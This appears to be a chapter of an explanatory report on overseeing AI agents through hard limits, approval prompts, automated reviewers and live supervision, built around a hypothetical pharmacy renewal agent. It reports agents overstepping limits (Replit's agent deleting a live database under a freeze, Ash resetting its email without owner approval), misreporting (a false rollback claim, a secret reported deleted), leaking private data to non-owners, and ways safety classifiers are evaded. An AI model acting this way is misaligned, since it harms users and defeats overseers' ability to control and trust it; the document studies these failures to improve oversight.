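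The renewal queue can avoid most of this problem because each request is separate. The agent can start afresh for each one with the full instructions, so no session grows long enough to need a summary. But an agent that starts afresh 600 times a day cannot notice that one clinic's share of refusals is rising. Following the instruction to alert the pharmacist about this requires a separate program that keeps count.

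### When the agent does not follow it

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. The agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reports that it nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

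When questioned, the agent produced an apology that mentioned panic and unauthorised commands. The PocketOS agent produced a similar confession. Such statements are weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates explanations the same way it generates any other text, including the false statement about the rollback. An observer may also be unable to tell whether the model disregarded an instruction or the instruction had dropped out of its context.

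A hard limit protects against both. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and plans for a mode in which the agent could only discuss and plan. With the two kinds of database separated, an agent that ignores a freeze during development should be unable to reach a live database.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attempt to provoke failures, whereas the Replit and PocketOS incidents were accidents. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents running Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, persistent memory, an email account and unrestricted use of the command line on an isolated machine. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The isolation kept them off personal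 computers, but little else outside the model limited what they did.

The agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for the email instead. The agent's training had made it respond more to the wording of the request than to what the owner needed to protect.

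Shapira and colleagues describe eleven such cases, as well as several attacks that the agents resisted, including a request to help forge an email. They aimed to show that these failures can happen under realistic conditions and did not estimate how often the failures occur. Their results are little help in estimating the error rate of a renewal agent with a few restricted tools, but they show why restricting the tools is worthwhile.

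### When nobody inspects the result

Several agents in that study reported a task as complete when it was not. In one case, a researcher shared a fictional password with an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It offered to reset its whole email setup, asked the researcher to confirm, and went ahead without consulting its owner. Ash then reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, because the reset had only cut off Ash's access to its mail.

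Anyone who had read only Ash's report would have recorded a success. Inspectors therefore have to compare the agent's account with evidence the agent did not write. In the renewal queue, the pharmacist could check the agent's log against the pharmacies' records of what they received, and count how many of the cases marked "passed to the pharmacist" had arrived.

Even good evidence is useless if nobody looks at it, as a trading firm found in 2012. The same case shows the danger of relying on people to monitor a fast system that has no hard limits.

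### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, an error in its automated order router led to losses of more than $460 million. The router was ordinary software, not an AI agent. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

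The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight was updating it for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When copying the new code to the router's eight servers, a technician missed one. Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

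When the market opened, the switch activated the old function on the eighth server. The function used to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and didn't retest the rest. The server therefore kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for every minute of trading.

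Staff could have caught the problem beforehand. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

None of the firm's limits could stop the router. A cap on prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. The account that collected trades the firm's systems could not match to an order had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block anything. The main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Senior staff saw a large position building up in that account at the opening, but could not quickly tell where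 it came from.

Knight's live response made the losses worse. The firm had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

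A federal regulation already required Knight to have better controls. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to the markets. Their controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer, and orders that are clearly wrong in price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them annually. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

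The rule requires the firm to set limits beforehand and apply them at the point where orders leave, but it does not require a person to approve each order. For the renewal queue, the pharmacy system could accept only one renewal per request and stop accepting any from the agent after 700 in a day. The sample instructions include neither limit. Nobody would think to tell a human assistant to renew each prescription only once. Knight's router similarly had no check that the orders going out matched those coming in.

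Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after it kept using data from a weekend test. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others might also send erroneous orders. A pharmacist who adds a rule about a single drug after each bad renewal could make the same mistake.

European law has no equally specific rule for AI agents, and the EU's AI Act does not define the term. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that any technical standard for the Act's cybersecurity requirements will have to address how a system's architecture limits an agent's privileges. It identifies enforcing these limits outside the model as a particular challenge for providers. It also reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not published guidance on agents.

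### The price of hard limits

A hard limit can cover only what somebody can specify exactly. Software could enforce five of the twelve sample instructions: the approved list and current dose, the ban on controlled drugs, the restriction on whom the agent may contact, the alert about refusals, and the halt when records are unavailable. Someone would still have to replace the phrase "well above the others'" with a number. The remaining instructions mostly depend on judgements that a pharmacy system cannot make, such as whether a patient is stable or whether one consideration outweighs another.

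Hard limits also work better against actions than against omissions. The pharmacy system can block a renewal that the agent sends, but it cannot detect one that the agent wrongly failed to send. The 20 daily refusals at the rural clinic would not violate any limit. Software could count them and alert the pharmacist, but it could not determine which of those patients should have received their drugs.

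Hard limits block legitimate exceptions as well as errors within their scope. A cap of 700 renewals would stop ordinary requests on the day before a long holiday, when many patients ask early. The opioid list would block a renewal for a patient with cancer pain whose supply runs out on a Friday evening. Better drafting would not fully solve this, because drafters rarely anticipate every exception, and each exception they add weakens the limit. If the pharmacy system accepted opioid renewals marked "cancer pain", the agent could get past the limit by mistakenly marking a request that way.

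Delaying an action sometimes does less harm than refusing it. Railway's 48-hour wait lets every legitimate deletion go ahead and still leaves time to undo a mistaken one. But delay suits actions that can safely wait, and a patient who has run out of medicine may be seriously harmed by it.

Another option is to apply the limit only to the agent's account and let the pharmacist override it. This binds the agent and still allows exceptions, but it takes up the pharmacist's time. At five minutes each, 20 opioid requests would take an hour and 40 minutes a day, and all 600 requests would take 50 hours.

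## Approving actions one at a time

An approval prompt holds each action it covers until a person approves or rejects it, whereas a hard limit with an override needs the pharmacist only when the agent reaches the limit. Most of the evidence on how well approval prompts work comes from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

### What happens at a prompt

The agent works until it proposes an action that its settings require a person to approve. Its software then pauses and asks the person to allow or refuse the action. If the person allows the action, the software carries it out and the agent continues. If the person refuses, the agent looks for another way to do the task or stops. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode requests approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

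Approval prompts differ in how much they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a range that starts with "Allow this action?" and no context. Most products print the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people cannot. Some add an explanation of the risk. The most informative displays preview the changes to a file or lay out a plan, but products rarely include these when asking about a single command.

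A person who sees only a command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval.

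In the renewal queue, a prompt that read "Renew lisinopril 10 mg, 90 tablets?" would give the pharmacist almost nothing to judge the request by. A useful prompt would add the date of the last visit, recent test results, the patient's other drugs and the agent's reason for renewing. Even that might not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. A third early request for an asthma inhaler in two months may mean that the patient's asthma is getting worse, even though each request looks ordinary on its own.

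### Thirty hours a day

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to read such a prompt, check the record and decide. The 600 daily requests would then take 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours. With eight-hour shifts, the clinic network would need about four full-time reviewers, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. Its one pharmacist would get through 160 requests and leave 440 patients waiting. Four reviewers could probably decide the requests themselves in about the same time, so the agent would save very little. The agent makes six errors a day, so even if the reviewers caught them all, the network would pay for five hours of review per error.

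People who face more prompts than they can read tend to read less of each one, which researchers call approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit it.

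Other users turn the prompts off. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 62% of users had used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. An organisation that requires approval for everything may therefore get less review than its settings suggest.

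### What an approval rate can show

According to the same post, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, though it acknowledges that most commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are reading the requests. A pharmacist who judged all 600 daily renewals correctly would refuse six and approve 99%. One who refused six at random would have the same approval rate but catch an error only about once every 17 days. Automated reviewers have similar rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model approved 99.1% of the requests it received from the company's own staff, and presents this as evidence that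 the model does not disrupt work.

A high approval rate shows how much work the prompts create for each refusal. At 97%, people answer about 33 prompts for each one they refuse. Checking whether they refuse the right actions requires knowing beforehand which ones are bad.

Users do, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people do not accept everything. This fits the effort that developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues put into planning. But developers may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does. The 39% measures disagreement, and nobody has reported how many of the rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans users accepted.

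People can also think hard about an agent's proposal and still adopt its view. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts worked with an agent on an evaluation of a fictional farm programme. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly assigned the agent one of two reasonable options to argue for. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. When they had already stated a preference for the other option, they switched 60% of the time. These choices were not errors, since both options were reasonable, but the agent's influence makes it harder to treat a person's approval of a plan as an independent check on it.

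### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic has measured a catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

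The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped and how many both missed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
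| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Under these conditions, requiring both the classifier and a human to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare testers who saw it early with others who saw it late. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot fully explain the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or not understood what the commands would do.

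Anthropic evaluated its own product and published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. The post also gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. These problems probably don't account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how a pharmacist would do with real patients.

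People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

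The conditions were easier because every prompt described the action in plain language and included the recipient or amount, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused. The catch rate depended heavily on the action. Only four of the 34 stopped the assistant from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 stopped it from announcing publicly that the user was away.

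The renewal queue resembles Anthropic's study in its long run of prompts and rare errors, but its prompts could be as readable as Yan's and its reviewers would be professionals. Four reviewers working a combined 30 hours would stop, on average, fewer than one of the six daily errors at a catch rate of 13.6%, and between three and four at 59.6%.

More prompts might make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer had to check all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, because the reviewer was less fatigued. Turan presents this as a consequence of the assumed fatigue, not as a finding about people, and the exact percentages mean little. But Anthropic's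 study did find the kind of declining catch rate that the model assumes.

### Putting a model in the reviewer's place

When Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode sends actions to a classifier instead, and interactive sessions now normally start in this mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent still has to request approval, but a model reviews the request instead of the user.

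Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier reviews and how. The agent can edit files within the project, or take actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without review. The classifier checks all other actions against what the user has asked for and against more than twenty written rules, with exceptions, about what to block. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. A second stage reasons through the case only if the first stage would block the action. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to asking the person.

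Both companies have published error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports error rates, from an independent test of Anthropic's system on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope vague.

| Source | Test actions | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | 17% | – |
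| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic actions that overstepped the user's wishes | 9.7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues | 160 actions the classifier reviewed in vague tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% is the most realistic of Anthropic's miss rates, but it comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

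Ji and colleagues got much worse results partly because they chose hard cases. The system also missed some actions because edits to project files skip its classifier, and an agent can sometimes do with an edit what it would otherwise do with a command. These edits made up 37% of the 253 changes that agents made in the tests. When Ji and colleagues counted the edits too, the share of overstepping actions that got through rose to 81%.

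Their test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it and reported what worked, the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

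In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly clicking to approve actions, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. OpenAI is similarly cautious about its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues write that testers misled it into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security.

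### Judgment written down beforehand

An automated reviewer still relies on human judgment. People write the rules in advance on what to block and whom to trust, and a model applies them to each action as it comes up. Automated approval is therefore a form of pre-instruction that works in real time, and it has the weaknesses of both pre-instruction and real-time oversight. The rules may be incomplete, as PocketOS's were, and the model may misinterpret them.

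In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without agreeing that it could overwrite the shared history of the code.

Deciding in advance also requires people to commit themselves, and many prefer not to. Another 35 participants in Yan's experiment first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask", which deferred the decision, for 114 of the 140 rules, and later approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions referred to them. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action individually, but reported feeling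 about as much in control.

Users of commercial products often cannot see or change much of what an automated reviewer does. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that was hard to inspect. If a clinic network uses a model to review renewals, the pharmacist needs to be able to read the model's rules, edit them and see which ones it applied.

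The reviewing model's error rates matter at this scale. Suppose it checked all 600 decisions in the queue, including refusals. If it performed as well as Anthropic's did on real actions, it would catch five of the six daily errors and raise two or three false alarms, giving the pharmacist about 20 minutes of work. If it performed as badly as in the tests by Ji and colleagues, it would catch about two errors and raise 189 false alarms, which would take more than nine hours to read.

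Neither forecast is safe to rely on. The coding classifiers flag actions that are destructive or reach outside the user's systems, and a wrong renewal has neither feature. A reviewing model might also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same provider and read the same incomplete record. The network would have to test the reviewer on the network's past cases, with pharmacists' decisions as the standard, before trusting it with live ones.

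### Where a person's approval is worth the time

Anthropic's March article says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and its August post still advises people to review those changes themselves. Almost no setting can remove Claude Code's approval prompt for some actions, such as deleting critical system folders. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

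Approval makes the most sense when the action is rare, a mistake would be hard to undo, and the person has the context and time to judge it. Approving doesn't become a habit if prompts are rare, and the wait is justified if a later check would come too late to undo the harm. People also seem willing to look harder when they can see that more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and Yan's participants were much more willing to stop a public post than a phone call.

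The opioid requests in the renewal queue fit this description fairly well. There are 20 a day, or one every 24 minutes, and a wrong renewal can do irreversible harm. The network could have the agent prepare each case and the pharmacist approve or refuse it. The prompt should show the patient's recent requests from every clinic, any other sedating drugs, and what will happen to the patient if the pharmacist refuses. Because the analysts in Anthropic's experiment so often adopted the agent's view, the pharmacist might do better to see the record before the agent's recommendation, though the experiment did not test the order.

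To check whether this works, the network could test its pharmacists as Anthropic tested its 1,053 participants. Each working day, it could plant one invented request with a known error among the real ones and set the pharmacy system never to fill it. After a month it would have about 20 results, enough to distinguish a pharmacist who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 14%, but not from one who catches 80%.

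## Watching an agent at work and stopping it

An agent waits at an approval prompt until the reviewer responds, but a supervisor who only watches has to keep up with the agent. To prevent harm, the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and act before the harm is complete.

Some agents leave no time for even the first step. The PocketOS database was gone within nine seconds, and suspicion does not help much at that speed. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts that the user whose database Replit's agent deleted had written key constraints in capital letters and was already losing trust after eight days, the day before the deletion.

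### The supervisor's delay

The renewal agent decides one request every 48 seconds on average. Suppose the drug-interaction checker starts returning blank results at 10:00, and the agent reads a blank as "no interactions". Under the sample instructions, the agent must stop if the checker is unavailable, but it may not recognize a blank result as a failure. The pharmacist takes 20 minutes to notice that the usual warnings have stopped appearing, 15 to find the cause, four to decide to halt the queue and one to halt it. In those 40 minutes, the agent decides 50 requests without a working check.

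Halting the queue before looking for the cause would have cut the number to about 26. Knight Capital's staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading.

The faster the agent works, the more requests it processes during the same delay. If the network let 600 requests pile up overnight and the agent spent five seconds on each, it would finish them all in 50 minutes and process 480 during a 40-minute delay. The network can give the supervisor more time by slowing the agent down. This does little harm if patients need their renewals within hours rather than seconds.

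Watching works best against persistent faults, like the broken checker, because the supervisor can still protect later patients. It does almost nothing to prevent the agent's six ordinary errors a day, because each is over in a single decision.

### Stopping is not undoing

Halting the agent prevents further decisions but leaves the earlier ones in force. The pharmacist still has to deal with the 50 unchecked requests. A pharmacy can cancel a renewal until the patient collects the drug. After that, someone has to telephone the patient, and any dose already taken can't be undone. If the agent wrongly refused a renewal, the clinic can still issue it, but the patient may have missed several doses by then.

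Stopping the agent can also do harm. About 75 requests arrive every hour whether or not it is running, and some come from patients who are nearly out of medicine. Pausing a coding agent over lunch usually hurts no one. Before the clinic network gives the pharmacist a stop button, it needs to decide who will handle urgent requests after someone presses it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents using Anthropic's models. Almost half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of their work. A Claude model judged each action from its immediate context, without seeing the customer's wider system. A prescription sent to a pharmacy, like an email, is harder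 to reverse than an edit to a file. Even at 0.8%, an agent that took 600 actions a day would take about five irreversible ones.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic also measured how people supervise Claude Code when they can choose their own method. It divided sessions into turns, each of which starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so in half of all turns the user had less time than that to spot a problem and step in. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

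As users gained experience, they approved fewer actions individually and interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises regulators not to require human approval of every action.

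The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

These figures do not show that the supervision was effective. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt, so the data do not show what share of harmful actions users caught. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% applied to experienced users, they would have interrupted to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

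The rise from 5% to 9% has several possible causes besides greater vigilance. People who switch off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action at the prompt, so some interruptions probably replace refusals. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Those who found the agent frustrating may have given up long before their 750th session. Within Anthropic, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The count alone cannot distinguish a supervisor who intervenes less because the agent has improved from one who has stopped looking.

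People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The data also come from before auto mode became Claude Code's default, so the 20% figure describes an earlier version of the product. Anthropic acknowledges that coding is a favourable case for this style of supervision, because people can test software before they release it. Checking a medical decision may take as much expertise as making it.

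### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Unlike usage data, an experiment can measure what supervisors overlook. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites and had people supervise an agent on them. Each site had a different dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked.

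Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. They could pause a recording, let it play on to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement.

Averaged across the 16 tasks, supervisors avoided the dark pattern 85% of the time, compared with 72% for people working alone. Supervisors avoided it more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changed a task's rate by about nine percentage points.

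Supervision does not account for all of this improvement. Without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

| Dark pattern | Operator alone | People alone avoided it | Supervisors avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | Asked the user | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | Asked the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
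| Forced disclosure of information | Asked the user | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | Asked the user | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration presented as compulsory | Asked the user | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| The other 11 | Avoided it | 70–100% | 91–100% |

Supervisors did best where the agent needed no help. They also beat people working alone on four of the five harder patterns, perhaps because the agent's pause drew attention to the choice. But at least half of the supervisors fell for the design on three of those five.

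Most supervisors stepped in at the first thing that surprised them, such as the agent skipping the terms and conditions, and otherwise accepted its choices. They often ended the task when they stepped in, which could avoid a dark pattern they had not recognised. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

Tang and colleagues attribute this lower awareness to attentional tunnelling, in which the supervisor looks only where the agent is working. Several participants examined the product that the agent had chosen and ignored the rest of the page. One said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen also divided their attention by showing the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The participants watched a recording,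 could not redirect the agent, and had no money of their own at stake, so a real supervisor might do better or worse.

A pharmacist who sees "Renewed: visit three months ago, no interactions" on the screen could develop the same tunnel vision, focusing on the visit and the interactions and overlooking the hospital letter that the agent never opened.

### Choosing what to watch

Showing everything would not solve this. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

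They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see enough of its work, control how it works and intervene in time. Products often concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Without such an account, a supervisor may not know when to pause the agent.

Their fieldwork followed a computational biology team that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out routine laboratory analysis. In one task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, called Ryo in the account, first looked at a plot of the left and right leg tips. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they do not, an earlier step in the analysis is wrong. This check takes a few seconds and does not require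 reading the agent's log.

It can still miss a serious error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them may shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate. In another task, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group, and the result happened to fall within the accepted range. The team found the mistake only by tracing how the agent had reached its answer.

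The renewal queue offers similar cues. The number of interaction checks that return a result should rise in step with renewals, so a chart of both might have revealed the broken checker in a few minutes instead of 20. But if the agent read each patient's blood test from one row too far down the table, the chart would look normal, and the pharmacist would have to open some patients' records to find the error.

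Passi and Singh present the leg plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team examined the outputs and logs after running the tasks instead of watching its agents continuously. The plot is a good example of a cue a supervisor could use, though nobody tested whether a person could act on it during a run.

The fieldwork also covers steering, which Passi and Singh use to mean pre-instruction, not redirection of a running agent. The biologists debated how much to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run.

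A clinic has no reason to withhold the solution from its agent, because it isn't testing the agent's ingenuity. Passi and Singh describe the difficulty it shares with users generally. With too little guidance, the agent may misread the goal or ignore a constraint, but spelling out every detail takes the time that delegation was supposed to save.

### When to take back control

A supervisor who notices several errors must decide whether to take over, and for how long. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical answer for a long project such as a coding task.

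Their model has two modes. In the human mode, a person chooses the next action and how much effort to put into checking. The AI still makes suggestions, so errors still happen. In the autonomous mode, the AI chooses the actions and a small automatic safeguard replaces the person's checks. The human mode is more reliable but more expensive.

The model assumes that errors cluster. Yan and colleagues distinguish false claims about the project from invalid actions, and allow either kind to make both kinds more likely. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script in the wrong location. About three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step. Each error raises the rate of further errors for a while, and the effect then fades. Statisticians call this pattern a Hawkes process and also use it to describe earthquakes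 and their aftershocks. In the researchers' simulation, it takes this form:

*error rate = baseline rate + (1 − checking effort) × effect of past errors*

Checking effort runs from 0 to 1, and the baseline is 0.6 errors per unit of time. If past errors are currently adding 0.4, the error rate is 1.0 with no checking, 0.8 at half effort and 0.6 at full effort. Checking can therefore stop errors from leading to more errors, but it cannot prevent the first one.

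The rule for switching does not wait for a fixed number of errors. It compares the expected value of continuing in each mode, taking into account progress, operating costs, risk and the cost of a handover. In the version that knows everything about the simulated project, the rate of switching is:

*switching rate = (advantage of the other mode − 0.20) ÷ 0.30*

The switching rate cannot go below 0 or above 4. The 0.20 is a handover penalty that discourages constant switching, so control changes only if the other mode is better by more than that. If the advantage is 0.80, the rate is 2 and the average wait before a switch is half a unit of time. A burst of errors favours the human mode, but the effect of those errors fades during a quiet period, which favours a return to autonomy.

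The rule cannot serve as an emergency stop because the wait is random. Yan and colleagues leave immediate overrides out of their model and assume that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it occurs. But the pharmacist would usually learn of a wrong renewal much later, if at all.

The test on recorded sessions examined only whether past errors help to predict later ones. The researchers took 163 sessions of coding agents at work on five software projects, fitted their model to 85 and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. It fitted those 78 sessions better than a model that ignored past errors, by 15.3 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 6.1 to 25.2). Averaged over the 52 errors, this is roughly equivalent to assigning each one a probability a third higher. A second comparison, using 950 benchmark runs, also favoured the model that used past errors.

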